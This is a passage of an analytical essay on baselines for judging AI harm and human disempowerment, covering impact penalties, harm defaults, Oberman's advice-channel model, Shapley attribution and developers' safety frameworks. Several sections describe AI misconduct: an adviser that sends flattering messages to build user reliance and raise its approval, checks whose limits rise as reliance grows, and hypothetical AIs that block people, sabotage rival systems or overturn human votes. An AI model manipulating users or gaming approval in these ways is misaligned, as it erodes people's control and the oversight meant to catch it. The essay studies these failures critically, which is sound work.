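They consider several replies. One is that people may ignore effects too improbable to foresee. But a fixed threshold that permits a small risk of killing one person would also permit the same risk of killing a million. Another is that people don't do harm when it results from someone else's free choice, but that would excuse an arms dealer who supplies a murderous dictator. The length and obscurity of the causal chain don't seem to matter either. If someone presses a button on a mysterious machine and a person in the audience dies as a result, the one who pressed it has killed that person, however complicated the machine is.

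A more promising reply is that the drive is fair to everyone in advance, because nobody is more likely to be harmed by it than helped. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the example of an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients. Everyone in town might have better prospects with this ambulance than without it, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use it.

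*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, suggests a reply based on the doctrine of double effect, which sets a stricter standard for harm that people intend, or use as a means, than for harm they only foresee. Someone who drives to the supermarket does not intend any later accidents. The post acknowledges that most non-consequentialists probably want more protection than this, for example against running over one person on the way to rescue five. MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to escape paralysis by acting to improve the long-term future. They admit that this is extremely demanding, since "your every motion must be at the service of posterity".

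An impact penalty can build in both asymmetries, because it is zero for inaction and truncation makes it count losses but not gains. Suppose that any answer an AI gives has unpredictable effects that leave 500 people 1 point better off and another 500 people 1 point worse off. If the penalty compares one history with another, person by person, it is 500 points for every answer and zero only for silence. Naiff and Goel raise the same problem and conclude that a measure of impact should count only predictable effects, which is also why Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities. If each of the 1,000 people is as likely to gain a point as to lose one, nobody's expected power changes and the penalty is zero.

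This is essentially the reply about fairness in advance, and it seems to work better for designers than for moral philosophers. Designers can also discount the distant future, which the argument mostly relies on. But the ambulance example shows that it is dangerous to look only at expected effects. Suppose an AI plans to lock one of six users, picked at random, out of their account whenever that speeds up work for the other five. Each user's expected power might rise, so the penalty would be zero, even though the AI knows that somebody will lose access. A penalty should ignore effects that nobody can predict, but it should still count a loss that the AI has planned, even if chance decides who suffers it.

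MacAskill and Mogensen also discuss whether staying still avoids harm. In their example, an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. Staying there seems much closer to killing than to letting die. They regard this case as unusual for people, but it may be common for AI systems, which are often already in the way. In one of Yang and colleagues' layouts, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. From then on, it kept the bystander out by doing nothing, and the step-by-step baseline would never penalise it for staying.

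Their own solution seems a poor model for an AI. An AI that could justify acting only by improving the whole long-term future would have a reason to seek influence over that future, which is the opposite of having a low impact.

### Defaults based on what people can expect

Some definitions of harm compare an outcome with how well off the person should be, rather than with the result of an inaction policy. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* calls this level the default and counts an outcome as harm only if it falls below it. The default can depend on what the person is entitled to expect. For example, suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin has no claim to the clubs, so the default is that he doesn't get them, and Batman does no harm. If Robin is Batman's long-serving caddy and has received a new set every season, Batman does harm him by keeping the clubs.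 Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts. If $u$ is how well off the person is, $u'$ is how well off they would have been under an alternative, and $d$ is the default, the harm is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d, u') - u\big),$$

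calculated for whichever alternative makes it largest.

For the trapped bystander, $u$ is 0 bits, and $u'$ is 2 bits if the assistant moves the box. If people in that building can expect to move around freely, the default is 2 bits and so is the harm, even though the assistant took no action. If they can't expect any help, the default is 0 and there is no harm. An assistant that couldn't move the box would do no harm under either default, because it had no better option. Under this definition, passivity can therefore be a fault in some roles and not in others.

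A default level differs from the default action that Richens and colleagues use. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* objects that, under Richens and colleagues' measure, an agent that takes the default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. The doctor has harmed the patient, but the measure gives zero harm because it compares the prescription with itself. The council's AI could likewise be judged harmless if its safe routine was to forward every request to a retired clerk. Richens and colleagues reply that the wording of a question usually implies a suitable default. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient probably wants a comparison with no drug, whatever the guidelines required.

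The two definitions also disagree about the pair of treatments that each leave 80% of patients alive. By Richens and colleagues' measure, only the riskier treatment, which kills some patients, does harm. By Beckers and colleagues' definition, the riskier treatment harms 20% of patients and the gentler one harms 16%. They compare both treatments and no treatment together, so a patient who dies after the gentler treatment can count as harmed if the riskier one would have cured them. This standard is stricter for an AI because it makes the AI responsible for every better option it passed over, up to the default level.

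*A Causal Analysis of Harm* can also assign blame for a loss that would have happened anyway. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees die either way, so a comparison with inaction shows no difference. The paper instead holds fixed the fact that the rebels never killed anyone. Without the bombing, the refugees would then have lived, so the drone counts as having harmed them.

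Richens and colleagues object that this method also blames people who could not have helped. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sniper never fired, the officer's decision counts as harm, although the soldier would have died either way.

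The same pair of cases can arise with power. An AI that strips a town council of its authority the day before a rival system would have done so should probably count as disempowering people, while an AI that doesn't resist a takeover it couldn't have stopped should not. A comparison with inaction gets only the second case right, and the method in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* gets only the first. The method of Richens and colleagues can handle both if analysts choose which causal paths to count, but *A Causal Analysis of Harm* warns that this freedom lets them tailor the result.

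People will also disagree about the default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* describes a patient who dies because a diagnostic AI missed a tumour that a human would probably have found, although the AI is more accurate overall. The family compares this outcome with that of a human diagnosis, while the hospital compares it with what could have happened under the best overall policy. The paper traces the dispute to these different defaults but does not settle it.

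Defaults for human power will be at least as controversial. People might disagree, for instance, about whether residents are entitled to speak at a hearing or only to receive a written reply. Custom is an unreliable guide because AI systems can change it. If they answer fewer complaints every year, people will come to expect fewer answers, and ignoring a complaint will eventually stop counting as harm. A council could guard against this by writing down what residents are entitled to before it deploys the AI.

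## When people have come to depend on the AI

An AI can also change what people are able to do without it. Suppose a water company lets an AI balance its reservoirs, and over six years the engineers who did this by hand retire or find other jobs. If the company switched the AI off tonight, some taps would be dry by morning. Compared with that world, the AI gives the town much more control over its water, and the measured gain grows each time an engineer leaves. In the ten-year example, this kind of comparison showed a gain of 15 points, although people would have had 5 points more if the company had never deployed the AI.

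Naiff and Goel use the term *future inaction baseline* for a world in which the AI stops acting from now on. They warn that this baseline leads to harm in tasks where a sudden interruption is harmful. As people come to depend on an AI, more tasks become harmful to interrupt, so the AI looks better against this baseline the longer people use it.

Medical researchers have a similar problem. *Antipsychotic Maintenance Treatment* describes trials in which patients who are already stable on a drug either continue it or stop. Those who stop tend to have more symptoms. This could mean that the drug was working, or that the patients are in withdrawal, which can cause anxiety and agitation that doctors may mistake for a relapse. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how the patients would have done if they had never started the drug. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises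 a trial with about 1,000 high-school students that included a comparison group who never had the AI. Students who practised with GPT-4 did 48% better than this group while they had it, but 17% worse in an exam without it.

Dependence also creates opposition to switching an AI off. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an online post, argues that whatever people build on a system is valuable to someone, who then has a reason to resist its removal, and that emotional attachment to AI systems will matter too, perhaps as much as economic dependence. In *Abortable plans*, by contrast, Yudkowsky (2016) calls a plan abortable if someone can readily switch it to having very little net impact on the world. The water company's plan isn't abortable, because no instruction to the AI will bring the engineers back.

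### How reliance grows

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, by Adam Oberman, models how people come to depend on an AI that can only give advice. This can happen even though they are free to ignore the advice, which makes the AI seem safe. For example, a driver asks an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, the driver follows them turn by turn and could not work out the route alone.

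The first equation describes behaviour as a mixture:

$$P(x_{t+1}) = \varepsilon_t\, P_{\text{advice}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, m_t) + (1-\varepsilon_t)\, P_{\text{own}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the person's situation in round $t$, and $m_t$ is the adviser's message. $P_{\text{own}}$ gives the probabilities of what happens next if the person does what they would have done anyway, and $P_{\text{advice}}$ gives them if the person does what the message recommends. The number $\varepsilon_t$ is the person's reliance on the advice. At 0.2, they follow it one time in five.

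In the second equation, reliance grows with use and fades with disuse:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Reliance fades at rate $\delta$, and $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly a message builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high $\eta$. Reliance grows more slowly as $\varepsilon_t$ approaches 1 because it has less room to grow. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a reliance of 0.2 becomes $0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.27$ in the next round. If the adviser keeps sending such messages, reliance levels off at $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$, which is two thirds in this example.

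The evidence for steady growth in reliance is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people discussed personal matters with an AI for three weeks. Compared with people given a neutral AI, those given a sycophantic one became more inclined to ask it for advice, relative to friends and family. The difference appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a quick rise than a slow accumulation. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person next time, though they made that choice immediately afterwards. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes an experiment in which self-reported dependency did not measurably rise over five weeks of assigned use. However, self-reports may miss the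 kind of reliance in the model, since a driver who gradually stops checking directions may not notice any loss.

### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman defines power as what a person can secure whatever the adviser says. For a goal $u$, this guarantee is

$$G_u(x, \varepsilon) = \max_{p}\, \min_{m}\, V_u(p, m;\, x, \varepsilon).$$

$V_u$ is how well the person does when they choose the best plan $p$ that doesn't depend on the messages, and the adviser then chooses the messages $m$ that are worst for that plan. Later rounds count for less, and the calculation keeps reliance fixed at its present level. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, greater reliance never increases what the person can guarantee, whatever their goal.

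By this definition, even a perfectly honest adviser can reduce someone's power. The driver who follows every instruction arrives safely, but would also follow a bad one. The definition draws on the republican idea that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

The disempowerment index subtracts what the person can now expect from what they could have attained alone at the outset, both judged by their original goals:

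$$\text{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V_t^{\text{actual}}].$$

The index is the sum of two losses, minus a credit for real help. *Displacement* is the loss from being steered into a worse situation. The *channel term* is how much less the person can guarantee at their present level of reliance than they could attain alone from that situation. The credit is how much better off the adviser's actual behaviour leaves them than that guarantee.

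For example, suppose a shopkeeper could have attained 100 points alone. She takes an AI's advice and signs a long lease on premises that are too big, after which she could attain only 85 alone. She follows so much of the advice that she can guarantee only 60. The adviser is better than the worst case, so she can expect 75. Displacement is 15 (100 − 85), the channel term is 25 (85 − 60) and the credit is 15 (75 − 60), so the total loss is 25 (15 + 25 − 15).

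The credit can hide a loss of control. If an adviser recommended only what the person was going to do anyway, the credit would cancel the channel term, and the index would be zero however much the person relied on the adviser. An auditor who wants to know how exposed people are should therefore report the guarantee separately.

### Counting from deployment or from a later date

The size of a loss also depends on when we count it. Oberman shows this with a world that has a good state and a permanent bad state. Suppose a retired teacher has a pension worth 1 point a month, and each month counts 95% as much as the month before. The secure pension is worth $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ points. Her adviser keeps recommending a transfer that would permanently end the pension. Her reliance stays at 1%, so each month she has a 1% chance of making the transfer.

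| Month | Chance that she still has the pension | Loss compared with the outset | Loss compared with ignoring the adviser from that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 37% | 13.8 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 5% | 19.2 | 0.2 |

Counting once, from deployment, gives 3.2 points. The teacher will almost certainly lose the pension eventually, but a payment in month 100 has a weight of less than 1% at month 0. In the third column, the discounting restarts at each later date and the reference stays at the original 20 points, so a pension she lost long ago still counts in full. Both calculations are correct, but adding the figures from different months would count the same pension many times.

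The last column moves the reference along with the date of assessment. By month 300 the teacher has probably lost the pension, and ignoring the adviser from then on would not restore it. The measured loss therefore falls almost to zero as the real loss approaches its maximum. An auditor can safely update the date of assessment but should keep the reference fixed.

American courts face a similar choice when someone volunteers to help. Suppose a neighbour promises to check on an elderly man every evening, so his daughter stops phoning. One evening the neighbour forgets, and the man lies injured until morning. The neighbour did no harm compared with doing nothing that evening, but if the neighbour had never offered, the daughter would have phoned. A court opinion published by FindLaw uses the second comparison, recognising a duty of care where a defendant's conduct leaves someone more vulnerable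 than if the defendant had never acted, including through reliance on the promised help.

Waisman (2024), in *Making Things Worse, Failing to Make Things Better*, argues that this comparison should generally decide such cases, with a narrow exception for bad faith in emergencies, though courts have disagreed. The rule leaves some people who receive help unprotected. If nobody had been phoning the man, the neighbour could carelessly miss a visit without liability, because the man would be no worse off than before the promise. An AI held only to this standard could likewise withdraw any help that people had given up nothing to receive.

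### When building reliance pays

An adviser's reward determines whether it has a reason to build reliance. Oberman studies an adviser whose reward in each round is the user's approval, $q(m) + \alpha\varepsilon$. The first term is approval for the message itself, and the second is extra approval from users who already defer to the adviser and so question its answers less. An ordinary answer earns the most immediate approval but builds no reliance. A *cultivating* message, which is more flattering and slightly less useful, earns $c$ less immediate approval but raises reliance by $\eta$ times the remaining gap to full reliance.

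In the paper's main example, $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95, and reliance doesn't fade during a session. If a user starts with no reliance, one cultivating message costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Sending it at the start of a session of $\tau$ rounds therefore changes the adviser's total reward by

$$-0.1 + 0.01\,(0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{\tau-1}).$$

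In a 15-round session, the later approval adds up to about 0.097, which is less than the adviser would lose by sending a cultivating message. In a 16-round session it adds up to about 0.102, which is more than the loss, so the optimal adviser sends one. The change in behaviour is small, since one message raises reliance to only 1%. By the same arithmetic, the optimal adviser would send 12 cultivating messages in a 30-round session, bringing reliance to about 11%.

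With unlimited memory, the adviser continues until the remaining room is too small for another message to pay for itself. That happens once reliance reaches

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = 1 - \frac{c\,(1-\gamma)}{\alpha\eta\gamma} \approx 0.47.$$

The adviser reaches that point after 64 cultivating messages in a row, then gives only ordinary answers. Reliance doesn't fade in this example, so the user goes on following nearly half of the advice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the stopping point would be about 0.90; with a discount factor below about 0.91, the adviser would never cultivate. Fading lowers the level of reliance, but the adviser may still keep trying to build it. In one case that Oberman computes, with growth of 0.1, fading of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, the adviser cultivates forever.

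The safety of a 15-round session depends heavily on the assumption that flattery reduces approval. If $c$ were 0.05 instead of 0.1, cultivation would be worthwhile in sessions of 7 rounds. If $c$ were zero, it would be worthwhile in any session longer than one round. Zero may be closer to the truth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who talked to a sycophantic AI rated its responses as better and said they were more likely to use it again.

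### Checks, caps and resets

A developer might certify an adviser before release by showing that users hardly rely on it. Oberman analyses a check of this kind, which measures reliance once, at deployment, and then allows any message that shifts the person's behaviour by no more than their current reliance. The shift is the largest change in the probability of anything the person might do or that might happen next. By the first equation, it equals the current reliance, $\varepsilon_t$, multiplied by the difference between obeying the message and ignoring it. That difference is at most 1, so no message can exceed the limit. If reliance grows from 2% to 47%, the largest possible shift grows from 2 to 47 percentage points, and the limit rises by the same amount.

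This result is partly true by construction, because it assumes a limit that rises with the thing it is meant to control. Few regulators would knowingly set such a limit, but a company could easily do so by checking only whether each new answer influences users more than they are used to. Every comparison would then start from the level set by previous messages, as with small losses that add up. A fixed limit on the shift would block some harmful advice but would still miss cultivation, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway.

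A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level $\bar{\varepsilon}$, whatever happens in the conversation. It limits the channel term to at most $\bar{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$. At a discount factor of 0.95, a person can attain at most 20 points. A 1% cap then limits the channel term to 4 points, but a 5% cap guarantees nothing because its limit is the full 20. These are worst-case limits. In Oberman's main example, where a person who follows the advice loses only that round's point, a 5% cap limits the channel term to 1 point out of 20. An adviser under a cap may still build reliance up to the permitted level, and the people who enforce the cap may come to depend on AI advice themselves.

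A reset returns reliance to its starting level after a set number of rounds. In the main example, resetting it to zero every 15 rounds removes the adviser's incentive to cultivate reliance. But it doesn't limit how much reliance an adviser could build between resets for some other reason. A user who follows half of the advice right after a reset could be following 57% of it by the fifteenth round.

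Neither measure fixes displacement. The retired teacher's reliance never rose above 1%, yet she almost certainly lost her pension in the end. Resets wouldn't save her pension either if the adviser kept rebuilding some reliance in each session.

Developers may also find it hard to carry out a reset, because they can wipe an AI's memory but not the user's habits. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot kept no information between sessions. Self-reported uptake of its advice still rose from day to day, and did not rise significantly faster in the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The increase was small, and the trial had no group without a chatbot, but the results give little reason to expect that wiping an AI's memory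 would reset the user's habits.

Short sessions can also encourage other kinds of influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which earns attention immediately but loses the user's trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead will use clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it.

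### Reliance, goals and skill

The model represents reliance as a single number, but a person may follow an AI's advice on every tax question and ignore its advice on how to vote. Someone who follows the advice 30% of the time could be doing so occasionally on every subject or always on a few, and the loss of power depends on which subjects those are.

The model also lets people respond in only two ways, by obeying the message or by doing what they would have done anyway. A real driver might infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can use messages this way can guarantee an outcome at least as good as the person in the model can, so the model may overstate the loss.

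Holding goals fixed can work against people who change their minds for good reasons. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. If the AI serves whatever preferences he has at the time, it loses 100 points for the first exposure and gains 100 for each later one, so converting him produces a net gain from the third exposure on. If it serves his initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, serving his initial preferences means keeping him one, and even bringing him back if he loses interest.

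Another option is to use the preferences people would have developed without the AI, which is a never-deployed baseline for goals. An AI that follows this rule doesn't try to help people improve their preferences beyond what they would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for handling changing preferences and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Initial goals seem reasonable to use for a driver who has had an assistant for a year, but a poor choice for a child who has grown up with an AI tutor.

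The model's most serious omission for judging dependence is that unaided skill never decays. In the model, a driver who stopped relying on help would navigate as well as ever, unlike the driver in the opening example. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that even within one experiment, people who lost their AI help solved fewer problems than people who had never had it.

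Suppose the shopkeeper has forgotten how to do her accounts, so that alone in her present premises she could now attain 65 points instead of 85. If she can still expect 75 with the adviser, she is 10 points better off than if it were switched off, but still 25 points below what she could have attained at the outset. To find that 25-point loss, an auditor has to use her original skill to calculate what she could have attained and her present skill to calculate what she can expect now. Using her original skill for both would miss any loss caused by the forgetting, and using her present skill for both would treat that loss as part of the starting point.

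Neither a cap nor a reset prevents this loss, since people can forget how to do a task even if the adviser has no incentive to make them forget. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. The water company, for instance, could have kept a few engineers and asked them to run the reservoirs by hand for one weekend every three months. This would have kept them in practice and shown the company what it would lose by switching the AI off.

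## Comparing with a world without AI

Most of the comparisons so far have used a reference world that lacks only the AI under judgement. The default trajectory without AI is the course history would have taken with no advanced AI at all, or without a stated group of AI systems. The difference could matter even at the water company. Its engineers might have left even if the company had never bought an AI, because the systems at other utilities had convinced them that the job had no future. The company would then have lost its engineers in a world without this one AI too, but would probably have kept them in a world without any AI.

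### One system, one developer or every system

In a hypothetical city, landlords use an AI to score people who apply for flats, and tenants use another AI from the same developer to draft appeals. An index of tenants' control over where they live stands at 55.

| What the reference world lacks | Index there | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The appeals AI | 40 | gain of 15 |
| Both of the developer's systems, with landlords buying a rival's scoring AI | 45 | gain of 10 |
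| Both of the developer's systems, with landlords going back to paper forms | 65 | loss of 10 |
| All advanced AI | 70 | loss of 15 |

The appeals AI gives tenants 15 points when the scoring AI is already in use, but they would have 15 points more than now if there were no advanced AI. Blaming the appeals AI for that loss would be a mistake, because it makes the loss smaller. The two middle rows differ only in what landlords are assumed to do without the developer's products, yet one shows a gain of 10 and the other a loss of 10. Anyone who removes a developer from the reference world therefore has to decide what its customers would have used instead.

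Amodei (2026), who heads the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. Other companies can copy its published safety methods, and they take more interest in a responsible practice when job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. But Amodei also concedes that this influence is strongest when the company is ahead, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Without Anthropic, its rivals might therefore be less careful but also slower, so whether the company lowers the risk depends on which difference matters more. Amodei thinks the company's record supports the strategy, but the head of the company is not a neutral judge, and nobody has observed a world without Anthropic.

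### Holding people at the no-AI level

One advantage of using the no-AI level as an AI's target, rather than the level on the day of deployment, is that it already includes losses that would have happened anyway. In the ten-year example, an AI that has to keep the index at 78 has no reason to obstruct the referendum, because people would have lost those 2 points without the AI.

An AI judged against a world without AI, unlike one under the never-deployed baseline, has a reason to obstruct other AI systems, which account for 18 of the 23 missing points. It could try to sabotage a rival's training, or lobby for a licensing law that no rival could satisfy. Switching itself off would not help, because people now depend on it and the index would fall to 40.

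The AI would also have a reason to interfere with choices people have only because AI exists, such as the choice to use it themselves. A student who lets an AI write all her essays may lose the ability to write one. A parish council that votes to let an AI set its budget gives up some control over its money. Both have less power than they would have had without AI, so an AI with this target has a reason to block the student from using AI and overturn the council's vote. If the penalty is an absolute difference, it also has a reason to take live captions away from a deaf man, because they let him do things he couldn't do in the reference world.

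The no-AI level can also be too low. Suppose that without AI, a drought would have emptied a farming district and left its index at 30, but an irrigation AI saves the farms and keeps the index at 60. With a truncated penalty, the AI could then take up to 30 points of control from the farmers without being penalized.

### Three systems, any one of which is enough

A dockworkers' union can close a port by going on strike, which gives its members a say in how the port operates. Three companies then each install an AI that can run the port without the dockworkers. Any one of these systems is enough to make a strike pointless and lower the dockworkers' power from 70 points to 30, and the other two don't lower it further.

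Let $L(S)$ be the loss when the systems in group $S$ are running. It is 0 if the group is empty and 40 otherwise. Removing system A while B and C keep running changes the loss by

$$L(\{A,B,C\}) - L(\{B,C\}) = 40 - 40 = 0.$$

The same holds for B and C, so each system looks innocent on its own. Removing all three restores 40 points.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, considers every order in which the systems could have arrived. It gives each system the average of what it adds:

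$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big( L(\text{earlier systems and } i) - L(\text{earlier systems}) \big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of systems. Three systems can arrive in six orders. In each order, the first system adds 40 points and the others add 0. Each system comes first in two of the six orders, so its share is $40 \times \tfrac{2}{6}$, or about 13.3 points.

A regulator who can ban only system A needs the figure of 0, because the dockers would regain nothing from the ban. But the same figure is misleading as a measure of responsibility, because each company could truthfully say that its own AI made no difference, and nobody would be held responsible for a loss of 40 points.

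The figure of 40 is the right one for a decision about all three systems together, such as a rule that no AI may run the port during a strike. It also measures what the dockers have lost to AI. Attributing the full 40 to each company would be wrong, because it would count the same loss three times, for a total of 120.

The 13.3 is useful if the port authority wants to divide the bill for the dockers' loss among the companies, because these shares treat identical systems alike and add up to 40. But no decision about a single system would return 13.3 points to the dockers. This is easier to see by comparison with a port that can do without dockers only if one AI runs the cranes, another drives the lorries and a third handles the customs papers.

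| Port | Points restored by removing one system | Points restored by removing all three | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one system is enough | 0 | 40 | 13.3 |
| All three are needed | 40 | 40 | 13.3 |

When all three systems are needed, only the last to arrive makes a difference, and each is last in two of the six orders. The shares are therefore the same in both ports. But removing one system restores everything in one port and nothing in the other, so a regulator could not rely on the shares to choose what to ban.

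The shares also depend on what counts as one system. If company A ran two copies of its AI under different names, each of the four systems would have a share of 10, and A would owe 20. If B and C merged their systems into one, their joint bill would drop from 26.7 to 20, and A's would rise from 13.3 to 20. Software is easy to copy and merge, so whoever sets the bill has to decide how to count systems before companies can arrange their products to owe less.

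Most real cases probably fall between these two ports. In the ten-year example, this AI lowered the index by 5 points beyond what the other systems did. Suppose that it would have lowered the index by 12 points, from 78 to 66, if it had been the only advanced AI. Its Shapley share is the average of 5 and 12, or 8.5 points, and the other systems, treated as one group, are assigned the remaining 14.5. An auditor who reports only the 5 points is assuming that this AI arrived after all the others.

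### When no system is at fault

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes something like the first port, but across a whole economy. Many competing systems replace people, who can lose their influence even if no AI seeks power or coordinates with another. thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, adds that the systems need not be misaligned or disobey anyone. Those who hand more control to AI do better than those who don't, and each handover leaves people with less control.

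The paper gives several reasons why firms would do this. A company that insists on strict human oversight may decide too slowly to compete. An AI can be copied for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also follow wage, safety and tax rules for human workers that have few equivalents for AI. If one firm held out, its rivals would probably take its customers, so removing that firm's AI from the reference world changes very little. This could be true of every firm, and an auditor who checked them one at a time might then find almost no disempowerment in an economy where humans had lost most of their influence.

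The last reason in the paper is that firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it, even before any AI can do the job. If nobody trains as a translator this year because of what AI might do in five years, a reference world that only removes the AI in use today would still lack those translators. To count this loss, an auditor has to use a reference world in which people also don't expect AI to replace the skill.

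*Gradual Disempowerment* also distinguishes *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from *relative disempowerment*, in which they remain well off but their share of economic influence shrinks. According to the paper, wages have made up about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can steer the economy largely because they earn and spend money in it.

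Suppose that without AI the economy would have a size of 100, all of it directed by human choices. With AI it has a size of 1,000, of which people direct 200. People direct twice as much as they would without AI, but their share has fallen from 100% to 20%. Human power has therefore grown if measured by what people can buy, but fallen sharply if measured by their share. The paper describes even the prosperous version as an enormous loss of potential, since humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chose.

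### The decline of the aristocracy

One objection is that groups have often lost relative power as economies grew, without any catastrophe. Industrialisation greatly reduced the aristocracy's influence, but most other people gained a great deal, and individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the economy was growing. Similarly, AI systems with their own goals could gain most of the power while people grew richer by trading with them. On this view, AI systems may also have interests that deserve weight. An index of human power alone would then leave out some of those who gain, as an index of aristocratic power would have in 1850.

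An obvious objection to the analogy is that people would have little to trade once machines did nearly everything better. Its defenders answer that people would still own land, businesses and investments, and could live on them as pensioners do. They add that the law would protect this property, just as it already protects each person from everyone else, who together could easily overpower them.

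That answer depends on whether people or AI systems earn the higher return. Suppose people own 90% of all capital and AI systems own 10%, and that people's capital grows by 5% a year and the AI systems' by 8%. After 50 years people own about 69% of the total, and after 100 years about 35%, although their capital is then more than 130 times as large as at the start. If they spend their returns, as many pensioners do, their share falls much faster. The objection is right that a group can become far richer even as its share of the total shrinks.

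It is less convincing about whether the law would go on protecting people. The aristocrats lost ground to other humans, in states that needed people to work, fight and pay taxes. AI could remove that need. Chimpanzees could not have used a legal system to keep humans out of their forests. If people's property rests on laws that only AI systems have the power to enforce, measuring what people own today will overstate what they can be sure of keeping. The history of the aristocracy is therefore a good reason not to equate relative loss with ruin, but only weak evidence that people would be safe after such a loss.

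### Reference worlds in developers' safety rules

AI developers already use comparisons of this kind when they judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. Their rules mostly concern harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but developers must also decide which other AI systems to leave in the reference world.

One approach is to freeze technology at a past date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that let a well-resourced team develop new biological or chemical weapons without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists, as it would have to if it had only the best AI models of 2023.

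A baseline with a fixed date also captures small increases that add up. If each year's best model raises a novice's chance of success by 3 percentage points, the fifth model adds only 3 points compared with the models already on the market, but 15 compared with the tools available before the first model.

Anthropic considered a no-AI comparison for another of its thresholds, which concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and decided against relying on it alone. Suppose that progress has never run faster than 10 units a year, and that it would now have slowed to 4 without AI tools but continues at 10 with them. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might well just continue. To cross it, progress must be at least twice as fast as the best sustained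 pace the company has observed without significant help from AI, which here means 20 units a year. This rule suits a threshold meant to detect a runaway acceleration, but it would be a poor way to measure how much AI has already changed, because it would not count the slowdown that AI prevented.

Other clauses use a baseline that includes other developers' current models, and cover only *marginal risk*, meaning the risk that one more model adds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists other publicly available models among the factors for judging whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It says the marginal risk of Google's own release is likely to be low if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

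OpenAI's framework is more detailed. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still using the framework that September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach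 the critical level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's policy sets more requirements for using this argument. The company promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

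### Marginal risk and the race between developers

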